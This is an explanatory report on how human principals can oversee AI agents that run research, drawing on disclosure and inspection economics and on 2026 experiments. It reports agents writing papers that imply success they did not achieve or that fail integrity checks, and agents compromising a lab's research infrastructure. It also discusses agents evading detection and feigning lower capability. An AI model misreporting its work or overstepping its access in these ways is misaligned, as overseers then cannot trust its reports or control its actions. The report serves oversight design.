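# Designing Reports for People Who Review AI-Run Research Only Rarely

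## Who reads these reports and what they decide

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human help. Given a research question, it writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and chooses what to try next. AI companies now use agents in their own laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. Some of these projects run for days or weeks. The people responsible for them check in only occasionally, by reading a report that is often written by the agents.

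Company directors, research funders and clinical trial oversight committees have long had to judge work from someone else's account of it, and over the decades they have developed rules about what such an account must contain. Judging work this way is harder in some ways when AI agents do the work, and easier in one.

### An example project

In an invented example, a company's training method produces models that answer 70.0% of a fixed set of test questions correctly. The company has measured this baseline so often that nobody doubts it. It gives a group of agents 90 days and enough computing power for 200 training runs to raise the figure. In each run, the agents change something about the method, train a model and score it.

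Scores also vary by chance, because training starts from random numbers and uses the data in random order. In this project, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two in three runs of the unchanged method would score between 69.0% and 71.0%, and about one in 44 would score above 72.0%. Even if nothing the agents try makes a difference, the company should expect four or five of the 200 scores to be above 72.0%.

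The company's director of research reviews the project once a quarter. The director is the *principal*, the person or body that answers for a project and decides its future but does not do the work. (Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on a principal's behalf, but in this report it always means an AI system.) The *review interval* is the time, or the amount of work, between the principal's reviews. In the example it is 90 days, or 200 runs, but one measure can change without the other. If the agents became twice as fast, the director would still review the project every 90 days but would have 400 runs to cover.

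The *run log* is the automatic record of every experiment, including failed and abandoned ones. Here it has 200 entries with settings, code and scores. The *reporting chain* is the series of steps that takes a finding from the agent that produced it to the principal who reads about it, for instance from an agent's note to a weekly summary to a slide.

Two things can go wrong along that chain without anyone writing a false sentence or intending to deceive. *Selective reporting* means telling the reader about some results and not others, so that true statements give a false picture. "Run 143 reached 72.4%" may be true, but it misleads a reader who is never told about the other 199 runs. *Optimistic framing* is wording, order or emphasis that makes results look better than the record supports. If 104 of the 200 runs beat the baseline, about what coin tosses would give, a report that opens with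 "most of the changes we tried improved accuracy" is misleading even if an appendix lists all 200 scores.

### From the agents to the regulator

Suppose that in run 143 the agents changed how quickly the model learns, and the model scored 72.4%. The agent in charge of the run writes a note. Another agent summarizes the notes from all the runs and puts run 143 at the top.

A supervising researcher reads the summary and decides whether the agents should continue along this line, drop it, or spend ten runs repeating the same settings to see whether the score holds up. An executive, here the director of research, reads a page and decides whether to stop the project, enlarge it, publish the method or build it into the company's next large model. The board reads a paragraph among many and decides whether to keep funding the programme and, for an important system, whether to let the company deploy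 it. If the finding reaches a regulator, the regulator reads a sentence in a filing and decides whether to ask questions, open an investigation or leave the company alone. That sentence may describe run 143 as "training improvements worth more than two points". The second agent left the other 199 runs out of its summary, so anyone further up has to go to the log to find them.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate). Agent output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. Agents therefore increasingly supply the analysis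 and status reports that people use to make decisions.

A decision to stop can also be temporary or partial, and it can shift computing power to other work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it needed for training, without waiting for a scheduled review. It also paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to deploy for two weeks. In August it put further restrictions on one model, Astra. Within a week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. A principal who reads "we have paused the project" would want to know what the project's computing power is being used for now.

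Readers outside the company may also have to judge a report without seeing important evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluator with extensive access to Anthropic, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its readers are far better off than readers of a report that leaves out evidence without saying so, because they know that something is missing and roughly what it is.

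*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whether staff understand the research they have approved. The auditors would send the same written report to the researchers concerned, their managers, the company's leadership and those responsible for governance, possibly including a regulator, so that no layer of management rewrites it for the next.

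### What is different from ordinary delegation

Managers have always relied on subordinates' accounts, but with agents the most obvious change is the volume of work to review. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort in its research organisation for every workday of human labour. In the example project, a director who sets aside two hours for the quarterly review has 36 seconds per run.

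Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work threatens human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. They studied code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of changed code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes that showed traces of AI, and to 46% for changes that did not. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. But the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183% over the same period, so the rate would have fallen by about that much even if reviewers had written as many comments as before.

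Agents also write the reports on their own work. Human employees do that too, but their manager can usually ask a colleague who worked at the next bench or a supervisor who saw some of the experiments, and has learned over the years whose "promising" means very little. These checks are weaker when the supervisor has not looked closely either. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another researcher there describes having one copy of a model read what another copy produced. Remarks by two individuals are weak evidence of how common the habit is, but a supervisor who works this way can pass on the agents' account without being able to vouch for it.

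Agents make review easier by leaving a fuller record than human teams do. A human team's failed attempts survive only in notebooks and memories, whereas agents leave logs, written reasoning and intermediate outputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways automation could improve oversight, and adds that companies can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. It also lists the quantity of experiments, code and decisions among the ways automation could make oversight worse. Nobody has time to read the whole log, but anyone with access can check a particular claim against it, which few boards could ever do with human research.

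### Review after the fact and control during the work

A quarterly report reaches its reader after the work is over. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use this difference in timing to distinguish control from oversight. Control operates before or during the work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either sets policy or comes after the event, often detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight still needs some form of control to prevent failures.

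In the example project, control is a rule that halts any run in which an agent opens the file of test answers. A director exercises oversight when they learn in the thirteenth week that run 60 used those answers. The director can throw out the result and tighten the rule, but by then the agents may have built 140 more runs on that result.

Anthropic uses both. One system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

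The boundary between a system and its outside reviewers is partly a manager's choice. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a human inspector at the end of an automated production line can be described either as part of the system, and so as a control, or as an outsider reviewing its output. A supervising researcher who redirects the agents every morning is near that boundary, while a director who checks the work four times a year is well outside it.

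Manheim and Homewood also explain why adding reviewers does not always work. People reviewing logs miss errors because they slip up or because they lack the understanding to recognise that kind of error. A second reader helps with slips, but adding a committee at the top will not help if no one in the reporting chain understands how the agents scored their runs.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

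In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They define oversight as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. This definition is broader than Manheim and Homewood's and includes some of what those two call control. The central quantity is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the work needs (demand) and how much people actually carry out. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to carry it out, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, and it can go unused because of cost or negligence. If the agents in the example doubled their output, demand would rise, and a director with the same two hours would have a wider gap.

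Ten of the fourteen metrics bear on oversight. The feasibility ratings below are those of Chan and colleagues.

| Metric | Bears on | Feasibility | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing humans, AI and mixed teams | Demand | Moderate | Results depend on how expert the humans are |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch | Capacity | Low to moderate | No information on whether AI would try it unprompted |
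| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | High | Models can recognise a test |
| Staff surveys on AI use | Capacity | High | Subjective |
| Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Oversight achieved, demand | Low to moderate | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Researchers' time by activity | Oversight achieved | Moderate | Hours are a poor guide to quality |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | Oversight achieved, demand | Low to moderate | People disagree about what a defect is |
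| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | Low to moderate | AI systems may evade detection |
| Number and performance of researchers | Capacity, oversight achieved | Moderate to high | Headcount changes for many reasons |
| List of what AI may do without approval | Demand | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

The defect count comes closest to what a rare reviewer needs because it tracks the gap directly. A company would draw a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, which defects were found, how serious they were and how long they had gone unnoticed. In the example project, someone could redo the analysis of 20 of the 200 runs. The defect count is also among the hardest metrics to collect. People can agree fairly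 easily on whether code has a bug, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a scientific result is wrong, and an error can surface long after publication.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics are lagging, so by the time they look worrying, the time to intervene may have largely passed. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they have automated, so the paper suggests that outside bodies corroborate the figures.

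Companies have since begun to publish such numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of agents' actions and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company to monitor such figures.

Bodkin and colleagues object that neither the proposal nor the published numbers include a threshold at which anybody must slow down or stop. For a principal this seems a more serious fault than the lag, since a figure with no agreed consequence doesn't help them decide. Bodkin and colleagues add that none of the published company figures measure whether staff understand the work. The closest is how often researchers step in to correct an agent, but a researcher can do that because the output failed, without understanding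 the code. Their remedy is an oral examination, without AI help, of the people who accepted a piece of research. If they fail, the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the gap in their understanding. This remedy is still untested. A first trial of 22 examinations would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, and a failure in that trial would not hold back any release.

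## What theory says about disclosure, inspection and selection

The oral examinations that Bodkin and colleagues propose are a laborious way to find out whether anyone can vouch for a report. Since the 1970s, economists have studied less laborious ways. They model how much a reader can learn from the account of someone with an interest in the outcome, and when that account is worth checking. Statisticians have studied the related problem of how to interpret a result that somebody picked out of many. Most of the economic models assume that the sender calculates what to report, which an AI agent may not do, but they yield numbers that a principal can use.

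### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose the sender of a report holds evidence the reader could check, such as a logged score. The sender can withhold this evidence but cannot fake it. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, withholding it does not help the sender.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford lecture by Smith, explains what economists call unravelling with an example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, an employer will guess 2.9 for everyone else, the midpoint of the remaining range. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing. Once they do, the employer's guess for the rest falls to 2.45, so students above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by revealing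 it.

The unravelling argument needs disclosure to be free and the reader to know that the sender has evidence, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its summary of this literature. Research projects easily violate both conditions. If unravelling worked in AI research, a director would treat any missing result as the worst possible one, and agents that cared about the director's opinion would report everything. The director would then hardly need rules about the content of reports.

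Disclosing a failed run in a one-page report has a cost because it displaces something else. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) gave disclosure a fixed cost, c. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and senders stay silent below a threshold T. A sender exactly at T must be indifferent between disclosing, which is worth T − c, and silence, which is worth the average quality below T, or T/2. So T = 2c, and with a cost of 0.05, senders withhold the worst tenth of results. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost prevents unravelling only if some senders would do worse by disclosing than by letting the reader assume the worst. Reducing the cost, for instance with a standard table filled in automatically from the run log, therefore helps even if no rule requires anyone to use it.

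*Information Divergence* applies the same reasoning to old evidence. A sender has an accurate measurement of something that keeps changing, and the reader does not know when the sender took it. If proving the date takes any effort or money, senders with fresh measurements prove it and those whose measurements are old enough do not, because a very old measurement is worth little more than one slightly older. So a director might reasonably suspect that an undated score in a quarterly report comes from early in the quarter.

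### When the reader cannot tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that the reader knows the sender has evidence, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. With probability q, the sender has nothing to report and cannot prove it. A sender with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no results. Duke University's lecture notes, *Disclosure models* (2025), call this the "benefit of doubt".

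How much can they hide? Let quality again lie evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that senders who have evidence withhold it below some level T. When the reader hears nothing, there are two explanations. With probability q there was no evidence, and average quality is 1/2. With probability (1 − q)T the sender is hiding a result, and average quality is T/2. The reader's estimate after silence is the weighted average:

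[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)T]

A sender exactly at T must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, so this estimate must equal T. Multiplying out gives

(1 − q)T² + 2qT − q = 0

and the positive solution is T = (√q − q)/(1 − q), which simplifies to √q/(1 + √q). The overall probability of silence turns out to be √q.

| Chance that the sender has no evidence (q) | Senders hide results below | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a result |
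|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Because of the square root, senders can still hide the worst 9% of results even when the reader is 99% sure that evidence exists. Smith shows that, however quality is distributed, the cut-off rises with q and stays below average quality, so nobody in this model hides a better-than-average result.

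A complete run log lowers q. If the report doesn't mention how a change performed on a second set of test questions, a director without a log must allow that the agents never ran that test. If they did run it, the log shows the director that they did. The log doesn't need to include scores, since a list of the runs is enough for the director to notice the omission and ask about it. This works only if the agents can't run anything outside the log.

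A sender with a long record can exploit the same doubt by showing only part of the record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trader whose audience does not know how long the trial period lasted. The trader can drop the bad months and present the rest as a complete but shorter record. Agents that tried 200 changes could likewise present 30 of them as the whole project. A director can prevent this by requiring agents to report the *full count* (the number of runs, tests and variants tried) next to the results chosen from them.

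Jung and Kwon also point out how a reader can sometimes tell that a sender has been withholding information. Managers release a result showing that things are less bad than feared, but only after investors learn some bad news from another source. The managers already had the result but preferred to stay silent until the bad news made silence worse for them. In the example project, an outside test that goes badly might prompt the agents to report a mediocre score from week three. A reader could tell from the date in the log how long they had been holding it.

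### Continue or stop

Many principals choose between only two options, which also weakens unravelling. In the grade example, the student gained from every improvement in the employer's opinion. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a reader with only a few possible actions, like a shopper who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. With such a reader, senders have no reason to prove more than it takes to get the action they want.

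Suppose the director continues any project whose expected quality is at least 0.4 on the same scale from 0 to 1. If the agents never report anything, the director estimates each project's quality at 0.5 and continues them all. Agents with excellent results gain nothing by revealing them, so the director never has reason to take silence as a sign of poor results.

If the bar is raised to 0.6, reporting nothing is no longer enough for a project to continue, but proving only that "quality is above 0.2" is enough, because the average between 0.2 and 1 is exactly 0.6. Every project above 0.2 can send that report and continue, and half of them are below the bar, even though each report is true and the director can check it. To prevent this, the director could require the exact figure and stop any project that doesn't provide it, or make the budget depend on the result so that better evidence always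 earns a larger budget.

### Claims that nobody can check

Much of a typical report consists of judgements, like "promising", that no log entry can confirm. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed statements of this kind, where the sender can say anything without penalty. They found that the reader can learn something, but only in coarse categories, and that the number of categories falls as the two parties' interests move further apart.

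For example, suppose the agents want the director to think that quality is 0.1 higher than it really is. Then at most two words can carry information, say "promising" and "unpromising", and the agents will use "promising" for everything above 0.3. The director knows this, and so estimates 0.65 after hearing "promising" and 0.15 after "unpromising". At a true quality of 0.3, the agents would like the director to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so they do not care which word they use. A finer vocabulary would fail because the agents would always choose the next word up. If they wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the director could learn nothing from what they say.

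Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies the case in between, where exaggeration is possible but has some downside for the sender. Almost every sender then exaggerates. A reader who knows by how much can correct for it in most claims, but many senders make the same claims at the top of the scale, where the reader can't tell them apart. A word like "breakthrough" may therefore be the least informative in a report. These results favour a report built from logged numbers, with few adjectives. The director still needs some judgements, though, because a score can't show whether a line of research is worth another quarter.

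### Paying to check

Townsend (1979) started the literature on costly verification with a model in which only the borrower sees how a project turned out, and the lender must pay for an inspection to find out. The solution is much like an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. The lender doesn't need to inspect a borrower who pays in full, because a borrower gains nothing by falsely claiming to be able to pay.

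A director of research has most reason to doubt reports of success, because good news brings the agents more computing power. The director should therefore use most of the checking budget on claims of success, starting with the headline result. A report of failure needs less checking if the agents had nothing to gain by failing.

Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that a lender can do better still by inspecting at random. A lie remains a gamble, and the lender pays for fewer inspections. In the simplest version, a sender who gains g from a false report, and pays a penalty F if caught, stays honest as long as the probability of an audit, p, satisfies

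p × F > g

If an inflated result would win a project 500 extra hours on a computing cluster, and the director audits one report in ten, the penalty must exceed 5,000 hours to deter the project from inflating its results. If the director audits only one in 100, the penalty must exceed 50,000 hours. A project with only 20,000 hours cannot lose that many, so the director would have to audit at least one report in 40.

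*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) adds the possibility that a violation comes to light without an inspection. A contractor can save money by skipping safety measures, but loses the whole payment if harm follows or an inspector finds out. Suppose the payment is 100, the safety measures cost 10 and the chance of visible harm without them is 2%. A contractor who complies keeps 90. One who skips the measures keeps 98 on average if there are no inspections, so the principal must inspect with a probability of at least about 8% to make complying worthwhile. If the payment were 200, about 3% would be enough, because the contractor would have more to lose. Fallah and Jordan prove that when visible harm is rare enough, no payment proportional to results can make a contractor comply without inspections. This probably applies to misreported research, since a false result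 may do no visible damage for months.

In a case study of their model, the contractors were identical except in how much they cost to inspect. The principal spent the entire budget on those who were cheap to inspect and left a significant fraction of contractors uninspected. A contractor therefore benefits from being hard to inspect. Agents that leave thousands of pages of disorganised logs would benefit in the same way, whether or not they meant to.

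Suppose the director has someone recheck 20 of the 200 runs, chosen at random. If the agents misreported one run, the chance of finding it is 10%. If they misreported ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 66%. Random checks are better at finding repeated misreporting than isolated errors, which is another reason to check the headline result every time.

A principal can also use past audits to decide where to look. New York City did this with illegally divided apartments. Inspectors had found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of the cases they followed up, and with predictions this rose to more than 70%. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) cite this success in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, but they point out that a principal who stops inspecting whatever looks safe gets no new data about it and won't notice when it becomes dangerous.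 In their model, such a principal does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. The best policy is to keep inspecting at a low rate even where nothing has gone wrong for a long time, which also deters violations.

The extra deterrence disappears if the people under inspection can see the inspector's data and work out what the inspector believes. That suggests hiding the record of past audits from the agents, which takes some care when they can read most of the company's files.

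### How long to wait between reviews

Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) sets out a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait before checking a process again. The supervisor adjusts the controls after each check, using the best information available, and before checking again estimates how much the next check is likely to improve those adjustments.

The following illustration is much cruder than Sheridan's procedure. Let each review cost c, and let losses run at a rate of a times the number of days since the last one. Over an interval of T days the losses add up to aT²/2, so reviews and losses together cost c/T + aT/2 per day. The cost is lowest at

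T = √(2c/a)

Losses would grow roughly like this if the agents had a small chance each day of taking a wrong turn, and every day after that was wasted until somebody noticed. With a 1% chance per day and $2,000 for each wasted day, a is $20. If a review costs $4,000 in staff time, the director should look every 20 days, or about every 44 runs in the example project, at a total cost of $400 a day. Reviewing every 90 days would cost about $730 a day, allowing for the fact that agents already off track cannot go wrong again. Smaller departures from the best interval matter much less, and reviewing every 30 days would cost only about 8% more than reviewing every 20.

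If the agents became twice as fast, they would be twice as likely to go wrong on any given day, and each lost day would waste twice as much computing power. The value of a would quadruple and the best interval would fall to ten days, which again covers about 44 runs. At least on these assumptions, a director should base the review interval on the amount of work done rather than on a fixed number of days.

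People may not choose well on their own. Sheridan and Rouse asked subjects to predict the output of a randomly disturbed system and compared their choices with the best strategy. The subjects tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when a long one was best. This was a narrow laboratory task, and a busy executive may well choose intervals that are too long.

Reviews can be announced in advance or held at random, and each choice has a drawback. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality switches between high and low. The firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely. Its income depends on its reputation, and a regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. If inspections come on known dates, the firm has a reason to work hard just before each one and relax afterwards, which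 Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". With random inspections, the regulator will sometimes pay for one soon after the previous one, when there is little new to learn.

The best timing therefore depends on the regulator's purpose. Random inspections, equally likely at any moment, are best for keeping up firms' effort, and scheduled ones are best for gathering information. Restaurant hygiene inspectors typically arrive unannounced, while aircraft get certain checks after every 400 to 600 hours of flight. When both purposes matter, the best policy is to leave each firm uninspected for a fixed period after each visit, then inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

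*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) presents a model in which the principal achieves the highest possible compliance with predictable inspections and no random ones. This is possible because the inspected party can report its own violations, and the principal suspends inspections while it does so. A director could borrow this idea by penalizing a team less for an error it admits than for one an auditor discovers.

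### Approving research when every result is public

A review may not be worth having even when reporting is honest and complete. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a researcher who pays for experiments and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives, so the researcher's only advantage is deciding when to stop experimenting.

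Suppose the director gains 1 by approving a good method and loses 3 by approving a bad one. The director will then approve any method that is at least 75% likely to be good. Suppose also that 30% of methods are good, that experiments cost almost nothing and that the researcher can apply only once. The researcher experiments until the probability reaches exactly 75%, then stops and applies. All good methods eventually reach 75%, and some bad ones do by luck. The director approves 40% of all methods, and a quarter of those are bad. The director's average gain is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0, the same as from rejecting every method unread.

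The director can improve on this by asking for more evidence before approving. But a researcher who expects such demands gives up sooner on methods that start badly, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the evaluator commits to a standard at the outset. The best standard is stricter than 75% but more lenient than the one the evaluator would insist on later. They see a similar development in US drug regulation, where 1962 amendments to the law let the regulator set standards before research began. Their result supports *pre-commitment*, which means writing down the measure of success and the analysis before the results are known. The case is weaker when experiments are expensive, because a demanding evaluator then makes the researcher pay for information that benefits them both. Society may then be better off letting the researcher decide when to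 apply.

According to a footnote in their paper, the same results hold if only the researcher sees the experiments and can choose which to disclose, but only if the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. For the example project, the evaluator would again need the full count.

An honest researcher should welcome the full count too. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) examines the case where the reader cannot see how much research was done. The researcher has to do more research to overcome the reader's suspicion, ends up disclosing everything, and is strictly worse off than if the reader had been able to watch. Henry does not conclude that disclosure should always be compulsory, because the extra research can benefit society and a rule that made it unnecessary could do harm. The argument for a rule is stronger in other cases, where researchers do withhold evidence.

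### The best of 200 runs

If none of the 200 changes in the example project makes any difference, each score is 70.0% plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the chance that one run scores below a given level is F, the chance that all n runs do is Fⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With normally distributed noise, the best of 10 worthless runs beats the baseline by about 1.5 points on average, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 200 by 2.7.

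Run 143 scored 72.4%, the highest of 200 runs. A single run of the unchanged method would score that high about once in 122 tries, but the best of 200 runs with no real improvement would beat 72.4% about four times in five. Run 143's score is therefore slightly low for the best of 200. Chance alone would produce a best score of about 73.5% or higher only one time in 20, the usual threshold for considering chance an unlikely explanation.

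The correction grows slowly with the number of runs, so the director doesn't need an exact count. Between 100 and 200 runs, it changes by only about 0.2 points. But confusing one run with 200 changes it by 2.7 points, more than the improvement the agents reported.

If some changes do help, the best score reflects both real improvement and luck. If the true effects of the changes are also normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of half a point, then only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from the changes themselves. The best estimate of run 143's true improvement is therefore a fifth of 2.4, or about half a point. Repeating its settings ten times would give a fairly reliable answer. The average of the ten new runs would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points and, as long as the original score is left out, would not be inflated by the luck that got run 143 chosen.

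Selection can make a reported result more informative if the reader knows how it was selected. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares one random observation with the best of k observations of the same thing, where the reader knows k. With normal noise, the selected observation is more informative. Suppose the score from a single run has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the agents run the same settings ten times and report the best score, a director who knows this can subtract the expected inflation of 1.5 points. The remaining error has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

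When noise occasionally produces very high values, as exponential noise does, the best of ten runs is less informative than a random run. A director seldom knows the shape of the noise well enough to rule this out. Even with normally distributed noise, the average of all ten runs would be more accurate than the best run, with an error of about 0.3 points. The favourable result also concerns repeated tries at one thing, which researchers have observed AI agents making, rather than a choice among 200 different changes.

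It also relies on readers making the right correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on an earlier version of this model. Participants acting as researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicts, but those who judged the results departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate. Stating the number of runs is therefore probably not enough. A report could work out the correction for the reader by printing the score expected from the best of 200 worthless runs next to the score of run 143.

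### Looking repeatedly at the same evidence

Choosing when to stop can mislead as easily as choosing among runs. Suppose the supervising researcher repeats the settings of run 143 in five batches of ten. After each batch, the researcher tests whether the average so far differs from the baseline by more than chance would produce 5% of the time, and stops as soon as it does. If the change has no effect, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five tests and about 19% with ten. It would rise faster if the tests were independent, but each one reuses the data from those before it.

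A director can still follow the advice to review fast-moving agents more often, because the risk of a false claim of improvement rises only when any look can end in a declaration of success. Looking for faults as often as time allows, and stopping a broken run on the spot, doesn't add to that risk. To declare success, the director needs either a single date for the decision or a stricter test at each look, as in the stopping rules of clinical trials. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall rate of false claims near 5%.

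### If the agents are not calculating

Most of the economic models assume a sender who wants something and can foresee the reader's reaction. It is unclear how well this describes an AI agent. A fine would do little to deter a system that owns no money, and neither would a loss of reputation if the system's work ends with the project. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) combines rewards with other things a company can grant or withhold, such as tools, computing power and permission to act in future. Withholding these can deter only an agent that values them. Tian treats an agent's objectives as private information, so the company may not know what would work.

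A company could also penalise false reports during training. If it can penalise only the ones it catches, the model may learn to avoid detection as well as falsehood. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) describes a related problem in hiring. A test that strongly affects whether someone is hired gives an unreliable candidate a reason to imitate a reliable one throughout, so the employer learns less from it. In the paper's model, this limits how intensively the employer can usefully test.

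Tian also discusses a point from earlier work on AI agents, that a capable agent can pretend to be less capable but a weak one cannot always produce results beyond its ability. A verified success is therefore better evidence than a verified failure. This qualifies the advice to concentrate checks on good news, because a report that something did not work would also need checking if the agent had some reason to want that line of research abandoned.

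Agents may also misreport without any strategy. An agent might leave out failed runs because most of the summaries it learned from leave them out. The director can then infer little from an omission about whether the result was bad, and can't rely on scepticism to bring out the missing results, so has to require them. Surprise reviews also lose their purpose if agents don't adjust their effort to the review date. The only reason to review their work is then to gain information, which favours a regular schedule.

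The runs for rechecking should still be drawn at random, because a sample picked by the agents would carry the same bias as their report. A random sample gives only a rough measure of how often the reports are wrong. If all 20 rechecked runs prove correct, as many as 26 of the 200 could plausibly still be wrong. The correction for reporting the best of 200 runs is the same whether or not the agent means to deceive, because an agent that sorts the notes by score out of habit inflates the headline result just as much.

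Deterrence can still work on the people in the reporting chain. A supervising researcher who signs the agents' summary could lose their job and reputation, and a company that files it with a regulator may be fined. The audit probability and the penalty matter to them in the usual way, provided they could practically check what they signed.

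## Experiments on what AI research agents leave out

Agents leave logs, so researchers can check whether the agents report their work strategically, as senders do in economic theory. In 2026 several groups gave agents open research questions and compared what the agents wrote with what they had done. Most of the agents' papers left out or misstated something important, although in one experiment the agents reported their failures more readily than many of the researchers had expected.

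### What the agents had to do

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two agents, one using Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours on GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only improvements within the task's scope. Fable 5's method achieved no gain. Both agents wrote reports implying that they had succeeded.

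In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, for follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had yet published. The scientists supplied 15 research directions and the conditions a paper on each would have to meet. Nine agents wrote a paper on every direction, 135 in all, with no time limit. The agents' instructions stated the conditions in full, including rules of conduct such as the requirement that every number match an entry in the logs. An AI judge then compared each paper with its code and logs. No paper met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

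In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two "shadow evaluations". In each, they gave an agent the main question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The questions concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to detect that a model's data have changed. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU time. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

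The earliest of these experiments used models from 2025. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) passed four research ideas through six agents in sequence, which handled the steps from choosing the idea to outlining the paper. A separate coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that got into Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for papers with AI first authors that accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Trehan and Chopra describe what went wrong but don't count how often, so their work is better evidence of how a report can go wrong than of how frequently it does.

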